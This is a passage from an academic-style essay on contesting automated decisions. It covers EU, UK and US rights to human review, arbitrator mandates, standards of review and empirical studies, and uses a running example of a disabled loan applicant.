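The formal methods give the arbitrator a precise question and the arguments on each side, which is more useful than a file identified only as a complaint. This may be their greatest practical benefit for an operator.

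The procedure has a serious weakness, however, because software can report a conflict only if somebody has entered both norms. If a bank encodes A and leaves out B, the framework has a single argument and no attacks. The grounded extension is $\{A\}$, the program returns an unqualified refusal, and nothing triggers a referral. Priorities can also go unnoticed. The system of Bouche-Pillon and colleagues includes implicit rules that appear in no regulation, some of which set defaults while others determine which rules prevail. Whoever writes such a priority rule decides a conflict before any case arises, and the official who reads the output may mistake that decision for the plain meaning of the law.

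The applicant therefore needs a way to add her own argument to the framework. She will probably write it in ordinary language, as a complaint that her allowance is real money and the bank ignored it. A clerk or a program then has to recognise this as a challenge to the definition of income, but may treat it as a data error instead. An operator that refers cases only when its software returns "undecided" will miss such disputes. It should also refer a case when the decision subject objects to the rule itself, even if the software gives a clear answer.

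## When the law gives a right to a human decision

A careful bank's own procedure requires it to refer the loan applicant's objection to a person. At a bank without such a procedure, she needs a law that entitles her to a human decision. Several laws now do this in some form, but they differ in which decisions they cover and how fast the operator must answer. Most do not specify what the human may do about a norm.

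### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so the loan applicant qualifies if nobody at the bank looked at her file.

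An operator may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles her to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain its own safeguards, but Article 22 does not require them to include human intervention. A person can therefore have a weaker right when an agency's software rejects her benefit claim than when a bank's software rejects her loan application.

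The human can be one of the bank's own employees, because the article only requires intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the body that decides why and how to use the data. The bank has a month to tell the applicant what it has done about her request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. The article does not require that the employee be able to change the result. Guidelines that European data-protection authorities first adopted in 2017 do call for a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision, but courts don't have to follow them.

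Article 22 also does not limit the grounds for contesting a decision, so the applicant can argue that "income" should include her allowance. But it sets no standard for the bank's answer. If an employee reads her letter, confirms that the policy counts only wages and upholds the refusal, the bank has arguably done everything Article 22(3) requires.

If the software counted the applicant's disability allowance, it would probably be using health data. Article 22(4) forbids solely automated decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The applicant would presumably consent, but the bank could still cite the rule as a reason to leave the allowance out. It would then be using a protection for disabled people to justify refusing a disabled applicant.

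### When a score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from a bureau. After a German lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the bureau SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. As Rijo explains, a score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

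The judgment also addressed an older disagreement over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) set out both readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. The Court treated the article as a prohibition, which makes a bank's solely automated refusal outside the three permitted grounds unlawful even if nobody complains. If the article were a right that people have to invoke, the bank could automate its refusals until somebody objected.

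The ruling helps someone who disputes a norm identify whom to challenge, but it can also split the dispute between two organisations. Suppose a bureau scores the loan applicant on her wages alone, and the bank refuses everyone who scores below 600. A human reviewer at the bureau could change what counts as income, but only one at the bank could change the cut-off. If the applicant objects to both the definition of income and the cut-off, she needs two reviews, because neither reviewer has the authority to settle the whole dispute.

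### What the operator must explain

A second ruling, in case C-203/22, dealt with what an operator has to disclose. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that the operator must explain to the person the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not use it to contest the decision. The Court suggested it might help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

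A company can no longer refuse to answer just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

In the loan case, telling the applicant that she needed 250 more a month would give her recourse but not an explanation. An explanation of the principles actually applied should include the rule that only wages count. But the ruling does not clearly oblige the bank to say why it adopted that rule, so she may get an explanation without a justification.

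### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also objected to a change that would let operators treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could take the same decision.

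The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. Their first compromise draft dropped the weakening of Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In April 2026 a note on the second draft, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the article would keep its prohibition, but part of the second change returned in the recital, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble. It would clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to decide. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) kept this clarification, along with the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision.

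Although the clarification appears only in a recital, it would make it safer for a bank with plenty of loan officers to claim that automation is necessary for its contracts. More applicants would then receive a solely automated decision first and depend on Article 22(3) to reach a person.

The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). In the European Parliament, a draft report from June largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament had not yet adopted its own position when the Council announced its position, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that negotiations can begin only once Parliament does so. The original Article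 22 therefore still applied in late October 2026.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Operators may now make significant decisions by software alone, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards apply whatever the operator's legal ground, including where a law authorises the decision. The UK has therefore weakened the prohibition but extended the right to human intervention to some people whom Article 22(3) leaves out. Like the EU text, the UK articles do not specify who the human should be or which norms that human may apply.

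### How a nominal human can remove the right

In both the EU and the UK, the right applies only if no human was genuinely involved in the original decision. This gives the bank an odd incentive to have an employee confirm every refusal before the letter goes out. If the employee's involvement is genuine, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant loses the right under Article 22(3) to have a second person intervene and to contest the decision.

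If the employee confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, which leaves very little time for a genuine review. Under the European guidelines, "a token review" does not take a decision outside Article 22, and the test under the UK act is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the UK test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and a minister can further define meaningful involvement by regulation. These tests are sensible, but the applicant receives only a letter with a name at the bottom, so she cannot see how long anyone spent on her file.

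A Dutch case illustrates the problem. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that complaints from 171 French drivers led the Dutch data-protection authority to investigate Uber. The authority found that software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or poor reviews, and permanently deactivated some for persistently poor reviews. According to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

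The authority and the company are still disputing whether a human made the decision, and have not yet addressed whether a low rating is a good reason to end someone's work. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022 and the fine from August 2026, so a driver who lost an account waited about four years or more for an official finding. A fine goes to the state and does not by itself reopen anyone's account.

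The SCHUFA ruling closes part of the loophole, because a score can count as a decision even when a person at the bank signs the refusal. But the case concerned a score that one company passed to another, and it is less clear how far the reasoning extends to a bank's own model.

Almada (2019), in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making*, argues that the right to human intervention works only if operators design for it from the start. He calls this contestability by design and connects it with the GDPR's general duty to build data protection into systems. In the loan case, a reviewer may see the ratio of 45%, the payslip and two buttons, one to confirm the refusal and one to correct an input. If the system has no field for an allowance and no way to record an exception to the policy, even a sympathetic reviewer can do little. Adding those features after a complaint is slow, and the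 bank would be doing it for one customer.

This argument seems right, although it is legal and conceptual and does not test any systems. Its weakness is that it depends on the right it is meant to support. If the bank can avoid Article 22 by adding an employee to its decisions, it has less reason to build anything for the reviewer. Responsibility for the design may also lie with someone else, because many operators buy their software. The Council's May draft would extend the duty of data protection by design to processors, companies that handle data on an operator's behalf. Some vendors of scoring software would then share the duty.

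### Laws that also cover partly automated decisions

Some newer EU laws avoid the loophole because they do not require the first decision to be solely automated.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, is the most relevant to the loan applicant. If assessing her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 entitles her to obtain an explanation from the lender, state her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. She has this right even if an employee signs every refusal.

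The directive also sets some of the norms. The lender must carry out the assessment in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. This duty supports the bank's argument that the allowance is not available for repayments. The directive bars lenders from using health data in the assessment, even if the consumer consents. The bank could record the 600 as regular income without noting what it is for, but whether that would comply with the ban is itself a dispute over norms.

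The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, takes a similar approach to complaints about removed posts and suspended accounts. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, whether software or a moderator made the first decision. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are exempt. Requiring staff to supervise decisions is weaker than requiring them to make the decisions themselves, and the article sets no limit on how many complaints one person may supervise. The platform must act in a "timely" manner, but there is no fixed deadline.

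This law covers disputes over norms. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to believe that the post was neither illegal nor contrary to its terms. A user can therefore argue that a post was not "abusive" as the terms use that word. It is much less clear how a user who accepts that the post broke the terms could argue that the terms themselves are unreasonable. Users can also go to an outside dispute-settlement body under Article 21.

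The Platform Work Directive gives the most detailed rights. It covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, and set 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The staff who oversee the systems need the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. Article 11 gives workers a right to written reasons no later than the day such a decision takes effect. They can also ask the platform to review the decision, and it must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

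If these rules had applied to the drivers in the Uber case, the drivers would have received reasons on the day of their deactivation and an answer two weeks after asking for a review. They could have argued that the deactivation broke their contract or a law. The test is whether the decision infringed the worker's rights, so a driver who merely thinks a 4.6-star minimum is too high would probably lose. Article 11 also excludes workers who count as business users under an older EU regulation on platforms, which has its own complaints system.

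Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, including many used to assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them and disregard or override their outputs. These overseers work for the operator, and a person affected by a decision has no right to call on them. Article 86 gives that person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, but no right to a review.

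An amendment to the Act has postponed these high-risk duties. It was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems and probably has little practical use until those duties apply.

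### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal right to human review of automated decisions. Among the states, California comes closest to providing one. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

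The rules give consumers a right to opt out of automation for these decisions, but a business can choose instead to let them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and analyse it together with other relevant information, including anything the consumer submits. California applies a similar standard to the original decision. Human involvement takes a system outside the rules only if the person understands the output, reviews it alongside other information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is clearer than "meaningful" and should make it harder to rely on an employee who only confirms refusals.

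The loan applicant would still get little from it, because California's privacy statute exempts personal data already covered by a federal financial-privacy law, including most of what a bank collects from someone seeking a personal loan. But federal credit law forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance. An American applicant may therefore be protected by a strong norm but have no right to a human reviewer. A European applicant has that right, but may have to look in her country's equality law for a norm against this kind of discrimination.

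Colorado's broader AI law, as passed in 2024, requires operators to offer an appeal against an adverse decision in which a high-risk system was a substantial factor, with human review where technically feasible. This would cover partly automated decisions, though operators could avoid human review by claiming that it is not technically feasible. The legislature later moved the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026 while it debated a rewrite, so the 2024 text may not reflect current law.

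### Independence and the choice of norms

None of these rights guarantees a reviewer from outside the operator.

| Law | Reviewer | Time to answer | Norms named for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Someone acting for the operator | One month, or three if complex | None |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Someone acting for the operator | None in the article | None |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Someone acting for the lender | None in the article | The consumer's interest, preventing over-indebtedness |
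| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff, at least as supervisors | "Timely" | Law and the platform's terms |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform | Two weeks | The worker's rights |
| California rules | A reviewer who can overturn the decision | 45 days, or 90 if extended | None |

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to providing independence by protecting the jobs of staff who oversee the systems, but it does not expressly extend that protection to those who answer requests for review. Elsewhere, a bank employee who repeatedly rules against the bank's policy has no special protection from the bank.

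Having the operator conduct the first review is cheap and can be fast, and the operator can change its own decision without an order. Courts and regulators remain available afterwards. But internal review works much better for correcting errors than for resolving disputes over norms. A bank has no stake in misreading a payslip, but it does have one in its definition of income, because changing the definition for one applicant means changing it for everyone in her position.

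The law's silence about norms allows two readings. On the broad reading, a right to contest a decision covers every ground on which the decision could be wrong, and the operator must give the reviewer enough authority to consider them all. The GDPR's wording allows this reading, and the ruling in C-203/22 supports it to some extent, since the Court wanted people to be able to contest decisions effectively. On the narrow reading, the operator only has to provide a person who listens and answers, and can decide which norms that person may apply. An equal-treatment statute binds the bank on either reading, but on the narrow one the applicant may have to go to court to have it applied.

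The generous reading better fits the purpose of contesting a decision, but an operator can follow the narrow one for years before a court corrects it. In practice, the reviewer's powers come mostly from the operator's instructions. If those instructions only let staff check whether the software applied the lending policy correctly, no reviewer can count the applicant's allowance.

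## The arbitrator's mandate and procedure

An arbitrator's mandate determines which questions he may decide and what he may change. The procedure determines how a case reaches him, what evidence he sees and how he issues his ruling. Where the law doesn't set them, the operator writes both, but it can draw on existing models. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposes borrowing from Australian administrative law, which people use to challenge decisions by government officials.

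In that system, only people with standing can appeal, which roughly means people the decision affected. When a decision is likely to go against someone, good officials warn her and let her respond first. Afterwards they tell her how to seek a review, and she can ask for a statement of reasons. The kinds of review available to her differ in what the reviewer may examine and order. Lyons and colleagues turn these features into questions for designers, such as whether an algorithm that reviewed its own decision would simply repeat it. The lead author compiled the list informally from her legal training and work in government agencies, so it is a practitioner's checklist rather than a tested design. It omits fees and panels, which an operator must also decide on.

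A law can prescribe a strict procedure while leaving the reviewer almost nothing to decide. Under US copyright law, a user whose post a platform has removed after a copyright complaint can send a counter-notice. To keep its legal immunity, the platform must then restore the post after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues, but nobody at the platform has to decide whether the post infringes copyright. The US Fair Credit Billing Act sets both the procedure and the norms. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and the statute lists what counts as a billing error. Article 22(3) of the GDPR sets neither the procedure nor the norms, so a bank in the EU makes most of the choices below for itself.

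### Who may refer a dispute

The narrowest rule lets only the decision subject refer a dispute. This keeps the number of cases down, partly for bad reasons. In the survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues cite, 245 chose not to appeal, and some said they did not know how or did not expect a reply. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of people applying for public services in the United States and India, found that applicants needed an explanation of a refusal but often could not act on it. Some were afraid to contest the decision, and some lacked access to legal knowledge.

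A wider rule also admits representatives, such as a union or a disability organisation. Diakopoulos notes that contesting a decision is expensive and that groups can bring more money, information and persistence to it. Interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals support the idea that people rarely contest alone. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, concludes from them that a person's capacity to contest depends on her dealings with officials and third parties. However, a representative may have different aims from the person it represents. A disability organisation may want a test case on the definition of income, while the applicant wants a loan before the car she hopes to buy is sold. Requiring her consent at each stage mostly solves this problem.

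The operator's staff and software can also refer cases, and they will catch some that the applicant has described as data errors. But they should not be the only route to arbitration. A clerk who refers a dispute about the lending policy is telling his managers that the policy may be wrong, and a bank that controls every referral can withhold the disputes it expects to lose.

### Appointment, payment and panels

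Suppose a bank refuses 50,000 loans a year, 2,000 applicants contest the refusal, and 200 of them raise a dispute over norms. If each ruling takes a working day, the bank needs about one full-time arbitrator. An employee is the cheapest option and already knows the policy, but the bank controls that employee's pay and promotion.

An outside arbitrator whom the bank hires case by case has no line manager there but still depends on the bank for income. The bank can send the arbitrator 200 cases a year or stop sending them, while the applicant will meet the arbitrator only once. A better arrangement is for all lenders to fund an independent body that appoints the arbitrators and allocates the cases. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service works in a similar way, funded by levies and case fees from financial firms and free to consumers. This arrangement costs more, and outsiders take longer to learn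 how a particular bank's software works. Charging applicants would recover some of the cost, but a fee deters people according to what they can afford as well as the strength of their case, and a fee of 100 is a greater burden on a woman with debt payments of 900 a month than on the bank.

A panel of three costs about three times as much as one arbitrator. If each member independently has a 70% chance of reading a statute as the highest court eventually will, the majority gets it right about 78% of the time. Three employees with the same training are hardly independent, so the improvement would be smaller. If no court will ever settle the question, a panel mainly reduces the influence of one person's views. If two of five available arbitrators would count the disability allowance as income, an applicant has a 40% chance of having it counted by one arbitrator drawn at random and a 30% chance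 with a random panel of three, so her result still depends on the draw. Panels are probably worth their cost for a new question that many later applicants will also raise, but wasteful for the tenth dispute about overtime.

### Which norms the arbitrator may apply

An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, asks on what grounds anyone can contest a decision if the algorithm did what it was programmed to do. The answer depends on the arbitrator's mandate. If he may apply only the operator's policy, and the software followed that policy, the applicant has no grounds. If he may also apply the law, the applicant can argue that the policy is unlawful. A wider mandate also lets him consider what is fair in the particular case.

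Each extension of the mandate has drawbacks. Staff can learn a lending policy in a few days and apply it consistently, but discrimination law takes legal training, and an arbitrator who misapplies it exposes the bank to a legal claim or needless losses. A mandate to do what is fair lets arbitrators correct injustices that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. But it also makes rulings harder to predict, and two applicants with the same finances may get different results because their arbitrators have different ideas of fairness.

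In Australian merits review, a reviewer reconsiders the whole decision. According to Lyons and colleagues, the reviewer looks at the facts, the law and the policy to determine whether the original decision was the right one. Since *Re Drake (No 2)*, a deportation case from 1979, the federal tribunal has normally followed lawful government policy but could depart from it where following it would be unjust. An operator could similarly let its policy decide ordinary cases and require an arbitrator who departed from it to explain why.

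### The loan case under two mandates

In the version of the loan case where the bank's policy defines income as wages, the applicant earns 2,000 a month, receives an allowance of 600 and pays 900 on her debts. Suppose also that an equal-treatment statute forbids lenders to use a rule that puts disabled people at a disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Such tests are common in European equality law.

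The first arbitrator may apply only bank policy. He reads the definition, checks the payslip, and gets 45%, the same figure as the software. This is above the 40% limit, so he upholds the refusal. He may think the definition is harsh and write to the lending department about it, but his ruling is correct under his mandate. A second review by a more sympathetic colleague would not change the result.

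The second arbitrator may also apply the statute, and he has three questions to answer.

1. Does the rule put disabled people at a disadvantage? The applicant compares herself with a colleague who earns 2,600 in wages, has the same debts and gets the loan. The bank compares her with a colleague who earns 2,000, has no allowance and is refused just as she is. The arbitrator has to decide which comparison the statute calls for, and the bank wins if he chooses the second.
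2. Does the rule pursue a legitimate aim? Both sides accept that protecting customers from unaffordable debt is one.
3. Is the rule proportionate to that aim? The bank argues that the allowance has to pay for care. The applicant replies that it could have asked how much of the allowance she needs for care before ignoring all of it.

Suppose the arbitrator accepts her comparison and her reply, and finds that she spends 300 a month on costs connected with her disability. The other 300 is available for repayments, so her income for this purpose is 2,300 and her ratio is 39.1%, and he overturns the refusal. If she spent 400, her income would be 2,200 and her ratio 40.9%, so she would still lose. The result changes at 350 a month.

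The wider mandate therefore gives her an argument that could succeed. It also means the bank now needs a way to find out how much of an allowance is free. In the EU, the bank would have to do this without using health data to assess creditworthiness.

### The standard of review

The standard of review determines how freely the arbitrator may replace the original decision. Under the least restrictive standard, he decides the case afresh. Under a more deferential one, he lets the decision stand if it was reasonable, even if he would have decided otherwise. A still narrower review examines only the decision-making process. Lyons and colleagues contrast merits review with judicial review, in which an Australian court can consider only whether that process was lawful.

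The outcome of a case can depend on the standard even when the arbitrator's opinion stays the same. Suppose the second arbitrator believes the bank should count part of the allowance.

| Norms he may apply | If he decides afresh | If he may correct only unreasonable decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that defines income as wages | Upholds the refusal | Upholds the refusal |
| A policy that leaves "income" undefined | Can overturn the refusal | Upholds it, because counting only wages is one sensible reading |
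| Bank policy and the equal-treatment statute | Can overturn the refusal | Overturns it only if no reasonable reading of the statute permits the rule |

An operator that advertises review under "all applicable law" but tells its reviewers to correct only clear errors offers a much more limited review than it seems to.

Deference saves time, since the arbitrator does not have to gather the evidence again. It also makes sense where the first decision maker is better informed. A model trained on a million loans may well estimate the risk of default better than an arbitrator who has read one file. But that training does not settle what "income" should mean, because the software only applies the definition that someone gave it. This suggests a split standard, in which the arbitrator defers on predictions but decides questions about norms afresh. Appeal courts in many countries similarly defer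 to the trial judge on the facts and decide questions of law themselves.

The bank can fairly reply that some of its norms are business judgments, and that it loses money if they turn out badly. An arbitrator has little reason to prefer a limit of 42% to one of 40%. The arguments for deferring to the bank are much stronger on such limits than on the meaning of a statute that binds it.

### Access to records and reasons

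An arbitrator with a broad mandate can still fail for lack of information. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman set two conditions, access to the normative reasons and authority to act on them, and a bank can easily satisfy one without the other. An arbitrator who can reverse any refusal but sees only "ratio: 45%" has authority without access, and can do little more than guess or follow his sympathies.

The arbitrator should receive something like an Australian statement of reasons, which contains the findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. In the loan case, the finding would be that income was 2,000, the evidence would be the payslip, and the reasons would be the policy's definition and its purpose. For an automated decision, the arbitrator also needs the inputs and the version of the software and policy in force on the day of the decision.

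The arbitrator should ask when the justification was first written down. The bank now says that it excludes allowances in order to protect disabled customers' care budgets. If the file shows that the bank originally excluded them because an old application form had space for only one kind of income, the protective reason came later. It may still be a good reason, but the arbitrator has less cause to defer to it as the bank's considered judgment.

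Operators often resist disclosure. Lyons and colleagues describe how the Houston school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, end their contracts. The company that designed EVAAS treated the source code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they could not meaningfully challenge a dismissal with so little information.

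A bank can reduce the conflict by showing the secret material only to the arbitrator. The applicant then cannot answer it, which is a serious disadvantage if the dispute is about how a model scored her. Letting an expert examine the material for her in confidence would be fairer but more expensive. Alternatively, the arbitrator could presume that whatever the bank withholds would have helped her, which adds almost no expense and gives the bank a reason to disclose. Secrecy is often less of a problem in disputes over norms, because the applicant needs only the sentence that defines income, which would be of little use to a competitor.

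### A hearing or papers only

Deciding a case from written submissions is quick, and a person who writes well and has her documents in order may prefer it. A hearing by phone or video takes everyone more time and favours people who speak confidently, but it lets each side respond to something it did not expect. Suppose the applicant argues in her first letter that her allowance is real money. When the bank replies that the money is for care, it becomes relevant that she spends 300 on care and has 300 left. If the procedure allows her one letter and no reply, the arbitrator never learns the figure that decides the case. A second round of letters would be enough here and is probably the minimum for a dispute over norms.

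Researchers have also tested how such procedures look to the people subject to them. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 participants a fictional loan approval process, varying whether it included explanations, human oversight, and a right to contest the decision. Human oversight meant that a person looked for and corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Each participant read about a loan for either a holiday or a home, assigned at random.

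Explanations led people to rate the information they received as fairer, and a right to contest led them to rate the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the purpose of the loan affected either rating. In exploratory analyses, participants could still give poor ratings to their voice in the process and their influence on the outcome, even when the process included an appeal. These analyses also suggested that human oversight might have made the process seem less consistent and more biased.

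The study of 267 people found no effect of human intervention on perceived fairness, but that does not rule one out. Yurrita Semperena, the study's lead author, reports in her dissertation that a later study found a positive effect. People's views also depended on who made the decision, what type of model the operator used and where the data came from.

A larger experiment points the same way. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each made eight choices between two hypothetical hiring systems with six features that varied at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let the researchers estimate how much each feature raised, on average, the chance that someone would choose a system.

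| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human re-reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
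| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues tested whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. They found that the value participants placed on an appeal stayed nearly constant across error rates, within a margin of three percentage points. Someone interested only in correction should value an appeal much more when errors are common. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, a system with a 30% error rate wrongly rejects 300 and one with a 10% rate wrongly rejects 100, so an appeal that reversed half of these rejections would help 150 people in the first case and 50 in the second. Participants may value having recourse for its own sake. Or they may have had no basis for the calculation, because the experiment did not tell them how often a re-review succeeds.

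The two experiments had different results on human involvement, perhaps because the human in the loan study checked the algorithm's work while the human in the hiring study made the decision. Participants also gave a fairness rating in one study and made a choice in the other. The results on appeals agree, and the hiring study suggests that a bank cannot make up for a missing appeal by improving its software. This matters particularly for disputes over norms because that study's error rate counts qualified applicants whom the system rejects, which assumes a settled definition of "qualified".

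Both studies measure how people react to descriptions, and neither tests whether reviewers reach good rulings. People might rate a polite hearing highly even if the arbitrator could not change anything. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about the reviewer's identity.

### Reasons, remedies and binding force

A ruling on a dispute over norms should state the question, the norm that the arbitrator applied, and why the losing argument failed. Many letters after a review say little more than "we have looked at your application again and our decision is unchanged." Writing out the reasons may take an hour or two. A standard template can reduce that time to almost nothing, but the ruling then loses most of its value. The applicant needs the reasons to decide whether to go further. The bank needs them too, because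 its lending department can't make much sense of an order to count 300 of the allowance without knowing where the 300 came from.

The arbitrator must then choose a remedy. Lyons and colleagues note that a merits reviewer can make a fresh decision, whereas a court on judicial review can only order the original decision maker to decide again. In the loan case, a fresh decision gets the applicant her loan at once, but an outsider decides to lend the bank's money. Returning the case leaves the lending decision with the bank and lets it check anything the arbitrator did not consider, but the bank could also find a new reason to refuse her. The arbitrator can limit this risk by stating how the bank must calculate her income and setting a deadline.

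Neither remedy helps much if she has already borrowed elsewhere. If the other loan costs her 30 more a month for two years, she ends up 720 worse off even if she wins. An arbitrator who cannot award compensation has to leave her with that loss, even though the bank's mistake caused it.

An arbitrator's ruling can be advisory, binding on the operator alone, or binding on both sides. Operators can easily agree in advance to advisory rulings, because they can ignore the ones they dislike. Publishing their refusals to comply puts some pressure on them, mainly if customers can go to another bank. A ruling that binds both sides ends the dispute, but an applicant who had to accept such rulings as a condition of borrowing may have given up her access to a court without noticing. Under the UK's ombudsman scheme, the final decision binds the firm if the consumer accepts it, and a consumer who rejects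 it can still sue. This favors the consumer, but the bank already has the advantage of having written the policy, the contract and the software.

Further appeals correct mistakes but add delay. In Australia, an internal review usually comes first, followed by an external review or a court. If there were three stages of three months each, the applicant would wait nine months for a final decision on her loan. A useful safeguard is to treat the operator's silence after a fixed period as a refusal, so that she can move to the next stage without waiting for a reply. The grounds for appeal can also narrow at each stage, so that an outside tribunal might reconsider the whole decision while a later court hears only questions of law.

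### Whether an internal reviewer is enough

The 43 public disputes that Pi and colleagues traced give reasons to doubt that operators respond to challenges by looking for the right answer. If they did, internal review would be enough. The disputes also help identify what an internal reviewer can and cannot overcome.

An internal reviewer can examine information that an organisation keeps secret from outsiders. Idaho claimed that the formula behind its Medicaid budgets was a trade secret, but an agency can show such a formula to its own reviewer. An employee with access and authority can also confirm a harm that a spokesperson has denied. When a user complained about the wellness chatbot of NEDA, an American eating-disorder charity, a vice president of the charity accused her of making it up. A reviewer could have checked her complaint by reading the chat logs, but the charity acknowledged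 the problem only after public scrutiny and confirming evidence.

Other tactics can turn internal review into an obstacle. Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate home care under Medicaid, and nearly half of recipients had their care cut substantially. When some of them sued, the state agency argued that they first had to exhaust its administrative remedies. The state's supreme court rejected the argument, but the plaintiffs had to litigate it. The agency also made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a wider audit of the algorithm. An internal reviewer whose mandate covers one file at a time unintentionally produces a similar result, because the reviewer can settle the cases of people who complain while the rule continues to apply to everyone else.

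The reviewer may also shield the operator from responsibility. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, defended a contested tool by saying that the tool only advised human decision makers. Pi and colleagues connect this with Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which front-line staff take the blame for a system they barely control. A bank employee who confirms refusals under a policy he cannot question is in much the same position. The bank can describe his signature as human judgment, and he may be blamed for signing if the refusal is unlawful.

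Outside authority does not guarantee a quick result either. After Idaho withheld its formula, the plaintiffs stopped trying to challenge the calculation and argued that the state had denied them a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. The new argument helped them secure a court-mandated replacement of the system in 2017. The state had still not fully implemented the replacement in 2026, about fourteen years after the dispute began.

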